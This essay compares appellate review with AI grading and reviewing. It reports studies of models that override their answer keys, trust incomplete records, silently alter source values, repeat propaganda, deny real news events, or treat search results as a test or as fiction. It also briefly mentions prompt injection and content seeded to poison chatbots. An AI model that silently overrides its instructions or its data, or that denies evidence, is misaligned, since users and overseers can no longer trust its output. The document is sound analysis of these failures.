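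The extra source has to address the disagreement. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents chosen for their similarity to the question, GPT-4o adopted the wrong value 38% of the time instead of 58%. But Claude Opus used a correct value only 78% of the time, down from 90%. A search for "chair of trustees" with this year's date would probably be more useful than four more pages about the charity.

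Asking the user makes sense when they know something that a search can't find, such as which Peter Cusack they mean or where they got the directory entry. Models may need prompting to answer that they can't decide. When Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models two equally plausible tables with no sources and the option "Can't be answered", 9 of them assigned that option an average probability of 20% or less.

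If the user can't help and no better source turns up, the model can report both answers with their dates: "The directory lists Brown. My information is about 18 months old and has Adams as the chair, so I'd check with the charity before sending the letter." The model should also say which answer is more likely when it has good reason to favor one. At odds of 180:1, presenting Adams and Brown as equally likely would mislead the user almost as much as naming the wrong person.

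## Checking another's work on a fixed record: appellate review and grading

Suppose an online marketplace's model refuses a refund for a phone with a suspect battery, and a second model checks the decision. If the second model decides the claim for itself from the file and disagrees, the marketplace has two opinions and no way to choose between them. Appeals courts avoid this problem by considering only whether the first decision was acceptable, given the evidence and the law. Models that grade answers, verify citations or review reports need a similarly limited task, and experiments show that they don't always stick to it.

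### What an appeals court may look at

An appeals court works from the trial's papers, exhibits and transcript. Under the federal rule, as reproduced by the Second Circuit, a party who argues that the evidence doesn't support a finding must supply a transcript of all the evidence relevant to that finding. If no transcript exists, the party may write an account of the hearing, even from memory, but the other side can object and the trial court must approve it. The trial court also settles disputes about whether the record is accurate, so an appeals judge who doubts the transcript doesn't correct it from personal knowledge.

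A model reviewing a report also needs all the relevant evidence. If it sees only the passages the report quotes, it cannot notice an omitted passage that contradicts them.

Appeals courts normally refuse new evidence. Robins Kaplan explains that these courts rely on the trial court to screen evidence, and that new material would let a party "move the goalposts". A battery test done after the refund decision might show that the phone was defective, but it wouldn't show that the first model's decision was wrong given the file it had.

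### How wrong a decision must be

An appeals court decides questions of law, such as whether collecting signatures counts as demonstrating, without deferring to the trial judge. The trial judge is no better placed than the appeals court to interpret a statute, and the answer should be the same in every courtroom.

Appeals courts defer much more to findings of fact. In a 1948 antitrust case against the United States Gypsum Company, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for "clear error". Even if some evidence supports a finding, an appeals court may reverse it when the evidence as a whole leaves the judges with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed".

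The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985) shows how much disagreement this test allows. A committee of four men and one woman passed over the only female applicant for recreation director, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, and chose a 24-year-old man who had recently graduated in physical education. The trial judge found that she was better qualified, that the committee had asked only her about a spouse's feelings, and that the male committee members were biased. An appeals court rejected those findings, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

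An appeals court must accept a trial judge's plausible account of the evidence even if it would have weighed that evidence differently. This applies even to documents, which appeals judges can read just as well as the trial judge. The case digest *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina; 19 Mar 1985* quotes two of the court's reasons. Trial judges gain expertise from finding facts regularly, and repeating their work would take up a huge amount of the courts' resources while adding little accuracy.

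These reasons are weaker for models, because a second run takes little effort and the first model may have no special expertise. But the same record can still support two reasonable conclusions. In *Cooper v. Harris*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about North Carolina's electoral districts, a state court had read the evidence differently from the federal trial court. The justices said that both readings might be permissible, and that they were reviewing only the federal court's.

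A reviewer who defers to the original decision must still read the record. Justice Powell, in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, agreed that the appeals court had misapplied the test, but worried that busy judges would take the decision as permission to skip a thorough review. Important cases may also need a stricter standard. Zobrosky, in *Constitutional Fact Review*, argues for an exception to *Anderson* when constitutional rights are at stake. Similarly, a marketplace could have a person decide afresh whenever a model bans a seller, but review the model's ordinary refund decisions only for clear error.

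Some questions mix fact and law. In a 1986 case about whether a group of workers were legally "seamen", an appeals court decided for itself that they spent most of their time on industrial maintenance. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have reviewed the trial court's findings about the work for clear error. The appeals court could still decide afresh what the law meant by "seaman".

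Trial judges also decide questions to which the law allows several answers, such as whether to give a party more time. An appeals court reviews these decisions for "abuse of discretion" and will reverse if the judge used the wrong legal rule, relied on a clearly mistaken fact or made a choice outside the reasonable range.

### Decisions that depend on their stated reasons

A decision can be right even though the reason given for it is wrong. Appeals courts usually uphold such a decision when it comes from a lower court, but not when it comes from a government agency. The leading case on agency decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

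The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it. The SEC accepted that they had bought the shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it approved a plan that made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other shareholders could exchange theirs for shares in the new company. The SEC explained it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

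The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The SEC then defended the order by citing its experience with reorganizations and the power they give to managers. The Court would not uphold the order on that basis, because the SEC had not relied on it when making the decision. The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

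The case went back to the SEC, even though this took four years, because Congress had given certain policy judgments to the agency. A court could not make those judgments for the SEC, just as it could not find a fact reserved for a jury. By contrast, the justices agreed that it would be wasteful to send a case back to a lower court when the appeals court could supply the correct legal reason itself. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts also uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, so agencies are under an unusually strict rule.

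A marketplace could use all four standards to review the refusal of the refund:

| Part of the decision | Standard | What the reviewing model should check |
|---|---|---|
| Which refund policy applied | Fresh review | Whether the first model chose and interpreted the policy correctly |
| Whether the battery was defective | Clear error | Whether the finding is plausible on the whole file |
| How long the seller had to reply | Abuse of discretion | Whether the deadline was within a reasonable range |
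| Why the claim failed | *Chenery* | Whether the stated reasons support the refusal |

If the first model relied on a policy clause that doesn't exist, the reviewer should send the decision back, even if it can think of a better reason to refuse. But if the only mistake is in adding the price and postage, the reviewer can correct the total itself.

A citation checker decides whether the cited page supports a claim. If it doesn't, the checker should reject the citation without calling the claim false, because the claim may still be true. A grader with a reference answer decides whether a trainee's answer agrees with it, and owes the trainee's answer no deference. A second examiner reviewing an essay mark is more like an appeals court, because several marks may be reasonable and a small difference is no reason to change the first mark.

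### Graders that disagree with the key

*Judging Against the Reference* tested whether models grade by the answer key when they think it is wrong. The 13 graders were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models. The researchers took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and the science collection SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

They replaced the correct entries in the keys with wrong ones in two main ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, a random swap changed the key from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, and a plausible swap changed it to the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

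For each question, the graders marked two answers, one matching the original key and one matching the swapped key, under both keys. The researchers counted a mark as accurate if it followed from the key supplied, whether or not that key was true. They subtracted accuracy under the swapped key from accuracy under the original to get the "reference-polarity accuracy gap". A gap near zero means the grader applied wrong keys about as reliably as correct ones.

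The table gives percentages for five of the graders on science questions with random swaps. The last two columns are for the swapped key.

| Grader | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Matching answers accepted | Contradicting answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
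| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected almost every answer. It was about as likely to accept an answer that matched the wrong key as one that contradicted it. Qwen2.5 72B accepted most of the true answers, which contradicted the wrong key, so it seems to have graded largely from its own knowledge.

Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less than random ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell by 22.0 points with plausible swaps and by 48.7 with random swaps. Graders' accuracy also fell more when the wrong key named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

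To check that disagreement was causing the problem, the researchers took questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original key and put the grader's answer into the key instead. The gap almost disappeared, so the graders could follow the marking procedure when the changed key agreed with what they already believed.

Prompting helped only a little in tests with GPT-4o. Explicitly telling the model to use only the answer key reduced the gap on randomly swapped science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while showing it worked examples left the gap almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking it to reason before grading increased the gap to 66.2, although it reduced the gap for plausible swaps. In one case, the key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The model reasoned that the correct answer was Shere Khan, then marked an answer that matched the key as wrong.

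The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of model graders, which is too strong, since GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four collections. But a business may well use a cheaper or older model to mark thousands of answers, so it should first test its grader with some deliberately wrong answer keys.

The standard grading prompt also let models answer only "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a grader that noticed a wrong key could report it only by giving a mark that the key didn't support.

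### Reviewers that trust an incomplete record

Models can also rely too much on their reference material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models detect when an answer cites a document no longer in force. Its main experiment used RFCs, numbered internet standards whose publisher records when a new standard replaces an old one.

In one question, the reviewer had to decide which document specified "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" in October 2026. The answer cited a standard from July 2011. Another standard with the same title replaced it a month later. The reviewer saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both, but the researchers removed any sentence from the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. Some prompts also included a line from a status record.

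There were 48 such mistakes and 48 matching correct answers, which cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With an accurate status record, the four reviewers each caught 47 or 48 of the mistakes, compared with 31 to 46 from the documents alone. The record also cut false alarms about the updated standards from 9 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 6–8 to zero for the other three reviewers. Ordinary software that looked up each standard in the record would have made no errors.

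The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 mistakes each model caught.

| Reviewer | Documents only | Record lists "in force" | Record lists "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
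| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every reviewer did worse with the damaged record than with no record, and usually accepted the bad citation without comment. The same happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but reviewers did little better with it than with "in force".

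A warning that the record was incomplete helped three of the reviewers, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 updated standards when given only the documents, none when also given the damaged record, and 8 again when the warning was added. It seems to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, when the best approach was to weigh the two case by case.

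These results are almost the opposite of the grading results, in which most models kept relying on their own knowledge. One likely reason is that the graders had already learned the science, whereas the reviewers had to infer a replacement from two abstracts. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the reviewers may have accepted the record because it looked official. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will generally rely too much on the record or too much on its own knowledge.

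Shah and colleagues counted a mistake as caught only if the reviewer gave the right reason, much as courts applying *Chenery* judge an agency by its reasons. This greatly reduced the count of false alarms. When an answer correctly cited the current standard, Claude raised some objection in 19 of 48 cases, but never that the standard was out of date. An earlier test showed why reviewers should also be tested on correct answers. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but also objected to 43 of 48 that had been current on the date in question.

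Shah and colleagues also tried legal clauses, using Indian rules on rooftop solar power. People checking the AI-built answer key disagreed with it on 18 of 60 cases, so the researchers draw no conclusions from that test. Legal amendments may be harder to spot than new internet standards, which often repeat the old standard's title and much of its abstract.

### Grade by the key and report doubts separately

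A grader should first mark the answer against the key and then record any doubt about the key in a separate field. Suppose the marketplace asks trainees how long buyers have to report a fault. The key gives 30 days, but the model grading the answers would otherwise answer 14. A trainee who answers "30 days" should get the mark, and the separate field could read, "The key may be wrong, because the policy I know of gives 14 days."

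The key may well be right, since the marketplace could have changed its policy after the model's training. Someone responsible for the course can check the key and, if it is wrong, correct it and regrade every trainee. If the grader had silently used 14 days, some trainees could have lost marks for knowing the current policy.

An extra field may not be enough. When Shah and colleagues let reviewers report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 hidden replacements, but none of the others did so for more than three. A safer way to check the key is to use a separate call that gives a model the question without the key or any trainee's answer. Software or another call can then compare the model's answer with the key. For a 50-question test with 200 trainees, this adds 50 calls to answer the questions and perhaps 50 more to compare the answers, while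 grading every trainee's answers takes 10,000.

A person needs to review these doubts, because most of them may be mistaken. Suppose 20 of a key's 1,000 entries are wrong. The checking model disagrees with 18 of the wrong entries and gives the right answer each time, but it also disagrees with 49 (5%) of the 980 correct entries, so only 18 of its 67 objections are justified. If the model overrode the key whenever it disagreed, 51 entries would be wrong instead of 20. If a person checked the 67 objections and resolved them correctly, only 2 entries would still be wrong.

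### When to stop or send the work back

Overriding the key can reduce errors if the key is very bad. Shah and colleagues mention a clinical test, built with a model's help, in which at least 27% of the answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. With 270 wrong entries out of 1,000 and the same rates of disagreement, overriding the key would leave about 64 errors instead of 270. Even so, the grader should stop and have someone repair the key rather than use either method.

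A few absurd entries in an answer key can be enough reason to stop marking. If the key gives a footballer's name for a question about boiling points and a date for the next question, the answers have most likely shifted by a row in a spreadsheet. Marking the rest of the test would only produce more marks that someone has to withdraw.

A reviewer should also stop if it lacks something it needs for the check. A citation checker that cannot open the cited page should report that it couldn't verify the claim, even if it remembers the claim as true. If the page is available but doesn't support the claim, the checker should send the claim back to the writer, who may have a better source. If a refund decision doesn't account for the repair shop's report, the reviewer should return the decision to whoever decides refunds, because weighing the report is their job.

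A reviewer applying the clear-error test should let the first model's reading of an ambiguous repair report stand if it is plausible, even if the reviewer disagrees with it. If reviewers sent work back whenever they disagreed, the marketplace would in effect be asking for new decisions until the two models happened to agree.

### Whether following a wrong key certifies an error

A trainee who sees a tick next to a wrong answer will probably think the answer is right. An appeals court doesn't have to uphold a finding it firmly believes is mistaken, so it may seem odd that a grader should have to approve an answer it firmly believes is wrong.

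But the court is reviewing the finding itself, whereas the grader is reviewing the trainee's answer against a record that includes the key. The court's conviction also has to come from evidence that both sides could see, and the court explains its decision in writing. A grader that overrides the key relies on stored knowledge that nobody else has examined, and nobody can tell from the mark that it has done so. It may also override the key inconsistently. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 42% of the answers that contradicted the wrong science keys and accepted the rest, so two trainees could know the same fact and get different marks.

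The objection is still right that marking an answer "correct" may be inaccurate when the key is wrong, even though "matches the key" would be accurate. If the grader has raised a serious doubt, the marketplace should hold back the mark or label it provisional until someone checks the key. If nobody reads the grader's doubts, the error will reach every trainee with the marketplace's approval. A business that won't assign someone to read them has a much weaker case for telling its grader to follow the key.

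## Harm from following sources too far and from overriding them

An AI grader that overrides its answer key can deprive a trainee of a mark, and an AI reviewer that relies on a damaged record can approve a bad citation. The same two errors can do more harm in hospitals, legal research and news searches, where there is usually no answer key to check against.

### False statements in medical notes and papers

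Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested whether models notice false advice in medical records. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, which explain a patient's treatment and what to do after leaving hospital. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the researchers then asked 20 models to identify anything medically wrong in these notes, in health myths from online forums and in simulated cases. (Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models.) One false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

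Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted false claims in 46.1% of cases when the claims appeared in discharge notes, but only 8.9% when they came from forums. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. One of the researchers concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. But the notes and forum posts contained different claims, and the models' training data probably included text debunking the forum myths. Changing the wording around the same claim provides better evidence. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed them, and fewer when it added that many people supported them.

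An earlier Mount Sinai study put one invented disease, test result or symptom into each of 300 cases. Six models elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors significantly, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found that warnings worked less well. They started with 203 questions about whether one treatment worked better than another, each with reports of real clinical trials. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, a different medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. All nine models mostly gave the answer that the altered trials supported. When the replacement was a poison, up to 80% of outputs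 showed no hesitation. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the replacement raised each model's rate of answering "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average.

The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so the models were partly right to follow them. But a competent reviewer who read that mustard gas had helped patients would at least point out that something was wrong with the studies. The models answered "uncertain" more often when they saw the question without the trials, so they had some relevant knowledge. Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model internally represented the word "toaster" as it read about a toaster used as a treatment. After about six mentions, the representation resembled that of a real treatment.

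False statements can also reach models through publications. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left that the condition wasn't real, including a thank-you to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

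The chatbots may have found the preprints through a search or learned about them in training. In the second case, a model could override a correct document with false information it had stored from the hoax.

People also fell for the hoax. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in a medical journal article that was later retracted. They could have avoided the mistake by reading the papers they cited. The two Mount Sinai studies and Mo and colleagues' experiment did not follow any patients, so they show a risk of injury but not how often injuries happen.

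### Legal answers from an incomplete extract

A source can mislead a model even if everything in it is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence let courts admit some statements that a witness made outside court. But in *Crawford v. Washington*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution keeps some of these statements out of criminal trials, because defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them. A model that reads only the Rules may wrongly conclude that a court can admit one of the barred statements.

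In *Judgement Day*, Murugapandian (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about 239 legal cases, once without documents and once with a search tool that supplied the governing statute but withheld the leading court decision. With the statute, the models' accuracy fell from 87% to 78% overall, and by 21 points on questions about out-of-court statements. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Murugapandian explains that the models applied *Crawford* from memory when they had no documents, but disregarded it once they had the text of the rule.

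This explanation is plausible, but the models never received both the statute and the decision, so some of the drop may come from adding any text to the prompt. As *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* describes, Murugapandian also told the models to reason like one of three kinds of judge. Accuracy fell by up to 12.1% when they had to interpret the law strictly by its ordinary meaning, but by as little as 3.8% when they had to focus on fairness and real-world impact. A developer who tells a legal assistant to stick closely to the text may make this error worse.

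The error is also hard for a lawyer to notice, because the answer matches the rule it quotes. Murugapandian suggests linking each statute in the database to the decisions that limit it, so that a search returns both.

### False claims in search results

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In mid-July they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All the chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

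Overall, the six chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's failed to correct most of them, with DuckDuckGo's in between. NPR also checked ordinary search links, counting the first page as a failure if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood. Stories went unchallenged less often in the chatbots' answers than in the links, and more often in the summaries. Someone who reads only the summary may therefore be worse off than someone who skips it and reads the links.

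The test was small, and Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the 30 questions. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Some chatbot answers contained a warning, but not always where people would see it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The caveat that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. Searching the magazine's website would have been a better check.

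A model that follows search results depends on whoever wrote them. When NPR asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, the chatbot noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate NewsGuard audit, DeepSeek answered a similar question by citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited a fake news site that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

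Some propagandists now write mainly for chatbots. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the network directly in March 2025 but began citing its posts on a Russian social media site. Web pages and clinical notes can also contain prompt injections, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

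### Denying recent events

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, *Wired* asked the free default versions of several chatbots why this had happened, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

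ChatGPT's first answer probably went wrong because the software did not start a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) gives this explanation, which is better than *Wired*'s claim that the training cutoffs were to blame. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on the answer.

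*Wired* and NPR each asked why a surprising event had happened. Rejecting the premise was right for the question about the monastery but wrong for the one about Maduro. A model without current information cannot reliably tell the two situations apart, so it should search before telling someone that an event did not happen. A person who had watched the news could dismiss ChatGPT's answer, but it might lead someone checking a rumour to distrust accurate reports.

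Evidence does not always change a model's answer. When Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles and images from 2025, it insisted that they were fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning still described real search results as satire, fiction or part of a test, although its final answers were nearly always reasonable. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a newsletter writer who asked Gemini 3 to edit a piece about recent events in AI. Its reasoning treated the piece as fiction, partly because of the date. A model that makes this assumption while editing might ignore factual mistakes.

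These are individual users' accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is. The same is true of Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, in which a user describes ChatGPT repeating in April 2026 that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, even after the user corrected it.

### Changing a document without saying so

People can at least see that a chatbot has denied something, but if a model changes a fact in a document without mentioning it, the reader has no reason to check.

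Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested how often this happens. They gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true and some altered, and asked them to turn each list into sentences. One altered list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical year, 1620, although its instructions were to preserve every value exactly.

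Such corrections seem to have been rare. Altering the facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. If silent corrections caused the entire difference and each lowered a sentence's score by 4 points, about one sentence in 80 would contain a correction. If each lowered it by a single point, about one in 20 would. Telling the models to treat the facts as authoritative made almost no difference.

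The measured size of the effect depended on which model graded the responses. Kochelka and colleagues got the figure of 0.049 from Kimi K3, whose scores agreed fairly well with human scores. A DeepSeek model that agreed less well with people gave a difference of 0.177, so a poor grader could have made the problem look more than three times as large.

However, the test may understate how often models correct famous facts, because a model has no reason to correct a fact it doesn't recognise as altered. The best model sorted only 54.2% of the lists correctly into true, altered and fictional, when guessing would give about 33%.

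Extraction carries a similar risk when a document contains an unusual value. Suppose a contract gives the buyer 13 days to pay, but a model filling in a spreadsheet enters the more common 30. Nobody reading the spreadsheet notices, because 30 days looks normal, and the buyer pays late. The evidence for this error is mostly indirect. Arbel and Hoffman found that models often guessed wrong when a missing contract term was unusual, but Sun and colleagues found that conflicts between a source and a model's beliefs made little difference when the model only copied a sentence. The risk is probably greater when the model has to rewrite or convert the value. Software can catch many of these mistakes by checking that each number in the spreadsheet also appears in the contract.

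### Which error is worse

When a model follows a source that contains an error, the error usually stays visible in the output, where someone can check it. If a summary of a supply contract repeats the contract's wrong withdrawal date, a reader who notices can find the clause and ask the other side about it. If the model has corrected the date, the same reader has no reason to open the contract and may miss a dispute over the price.

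A citation doesn't always provide this trace. ASIS International describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union in which 31% of AI answers about the news had sourcing problems, such as attributing incorrect information to a news outlet. NPR mentions another study in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. In the legal test, the extract supported the wrong answer, and the reader would have needed to know which court decision was missing to notice the error.

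The two errors also spread differently. A typing mistake in a contract affects only the people who use that contract. A model's outdated belief can lead to the same wrong answer for everyone who asks about the subject, possibly millions of people, even if their documents differ. A false web page can also reach many people, but search companies can sometimes respond quickly. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. By contrast, Gemini's confusion about the date was still causing trouble three months after Karpathy noticed it.

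| Task | Usually the worse error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or translation | Override | The reader cannot tell what the document contained |
| Extraction | Override | A typical value can hide an unusual one |
| Grading to a key | Override | The marks no longer measure agreement with the key |
| Deciding a dispute | Override | The losing side cannot answer knowledge it never saw |
| Checking a document for errors | Deference | The model repeats the mistakes it should find |
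| Medical advice | Deference | The patient may act on a dangerous instruction |
| Legal research | Deference | The extract may omit a decision that changes the answer |
| Recent news | Depends on the sources | Reports may be newer than the model's knowledge, but they may also be propaganda |

For medical advice, override is the worse error if the document is newer than the model's knowledge, as a current leaflet might be.

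Even in a summary, following a source can be dangerous if the model adds no comment. If a summary of the discharge note repeats the advice about cold milk without comment, the next doctor may assume that someone has checked it. But if the summary leaves the advice out, the doctor won't know what the hospital told the patient, so it should report the advice and add a warning, as with the outdated medicine leaflet.

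### Whether newer models make fewer errors

In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the web.

If all the other replies corrected the false claim, the share of correct replies rose from 51% to 65%. But among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false replies also rose, from 18 out of 69 (26%) to 35%. Answering more questions therefore doesn't fully explain the increase in false replies, unless the questions that chatbots had previously declined were harder. Web search gave chatbots newer information but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

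The results from 2026 look somewhat better. The chatbots in NPR's test failed about a quarter of the time, even though NPR counted partly correct answers as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots left falsehoods favourable to China uncorrected 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly by declining to answer. These tests used different questions from the 2025 audit, so they are only weak evidence of improvement. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections.

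In medicine, the benefit of larger models seems to depend on the task. In the study of discharge notes, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. But size made little difference when Mo and colleagues asked models what a set of trials showed. Larger models may be better at finding errors when asked to look for them, but not much better at pointing them out during other work.

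None of these studies measured both errors in the same models over time. A company could make its chatbot repeat fewer falsehoods by training it to doubt surprising claims. The company would then need a second test, with surprising but true news, to find out whether the chatbot had become more likely to deny real events.

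## Reporting what was set aside and testing whether the model complied

Readers of a model's answer usually cannot tell whether the model followed its source or overrode it. To address this, a developer can have the model list the information from outside the source that it left out, and can test the model on deliberately changed documents. Courts have a long-standing procedure for recording what a decision left out.

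### The offer of proof

Suppose the buyer of the second-hand phone sues the seller and calls a repairer to testify that phones of this make often have bad batteries. The judge excludes the testimony, and the jury finds for the seller. If the buyer appeals, the higher court needs to know what the repairer would have said. Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Indiana University's *Rule 103. Rulings on Evidence* reproduces, therefore lets the buyer challenge the ruling only if the buyer's lawyer told the judge the substance of the excluded evidence (an "offer of proof") or the substance was obvious from the context.

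The jury should not hear an offer of proof. The version of the rule on the North Dakota Courts website requires judges to keep inadmissible evidence from reaching jurors "by any means", including an offer of proof made within their hearing. The judge may also have the witness answer questions for the record, which gives a fuller account than the lawyer's description. The jurors then decide without the testimony, but the record preserves it for the judges who review whether excluding it was a mistake.

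### An answer in three parts

A model working from a closed record can do something similar by dividing its answer into three parts. It first reports what the sources support and where they support it. It then lists any facts it added, such as the day of the week. Parties in court can ask for a hearing on a judicially noticed fact, but a reader can question an addition only if the model discloses it. Finally, the model states what it believes but did not use, as a party does when making an offer of proof.

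Suppose the manufacturer asks when payment is due under the supply contract and when the price rises. The model could answer:

> From the contract: Payment is due on 31 January 2021, or on the next working day if that date falls on a weekend (clause 4). The price rises by 3% for goods shipped after "the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the European Union on 31 January 2021" (clause 9).
>
> Added: 31 January 2021 was a Sunday, so payment is due on Monday 1 February unless that was a public holiday.
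>
> Not used: I believe the withdrawal took place on 31 January 2020. If so, the parties may disagree about the price of goods shipped between the two dates.

Someone who only wants the contract's terms can stop after the first paragraph. An auditor can check the first paragraph against the contract, the second against a calendar, and the third against an outside source.

The third part should include a belief only if it contradicts a source or would change the answer, because many of a model's beliefs about the European Union won't help the manufacturer. The model should write this part last, or in a separate call, so that these beliefs don't influence the rest of the answer.

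The comparison with courts is weaker here because a lawyer making an offer of proof knows what the jury did not hear, while a model may list a belief as unused even though it influenced the answer. GPT-5's knowledge of economic data, for example, influenced its forecasts when it was told to forecast from an earlier date.

### Who should see what the model left out

The staff member deciding the phone refund should not see a note about the make's bad batteries until the seller has had a chance to respond. Telling the staff member to ignore the note would probably not be enough, judging by the experiments on mock jurors.

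Similarly, in blind grading, if two people mark the same essay independently and one reads the model's doubts about the answer key, their agreement is weaker evidence that the mark is right. A trainee shouldn't see those doubts either while others have yet to sit the test, because the doubts would reveal the key.

In all these cases, the note should go to someone else, such as the person responsible for the key or a supervisor who can add evidence to the refund file. If no such person exists, withholding the note has the same effect as deleting it.

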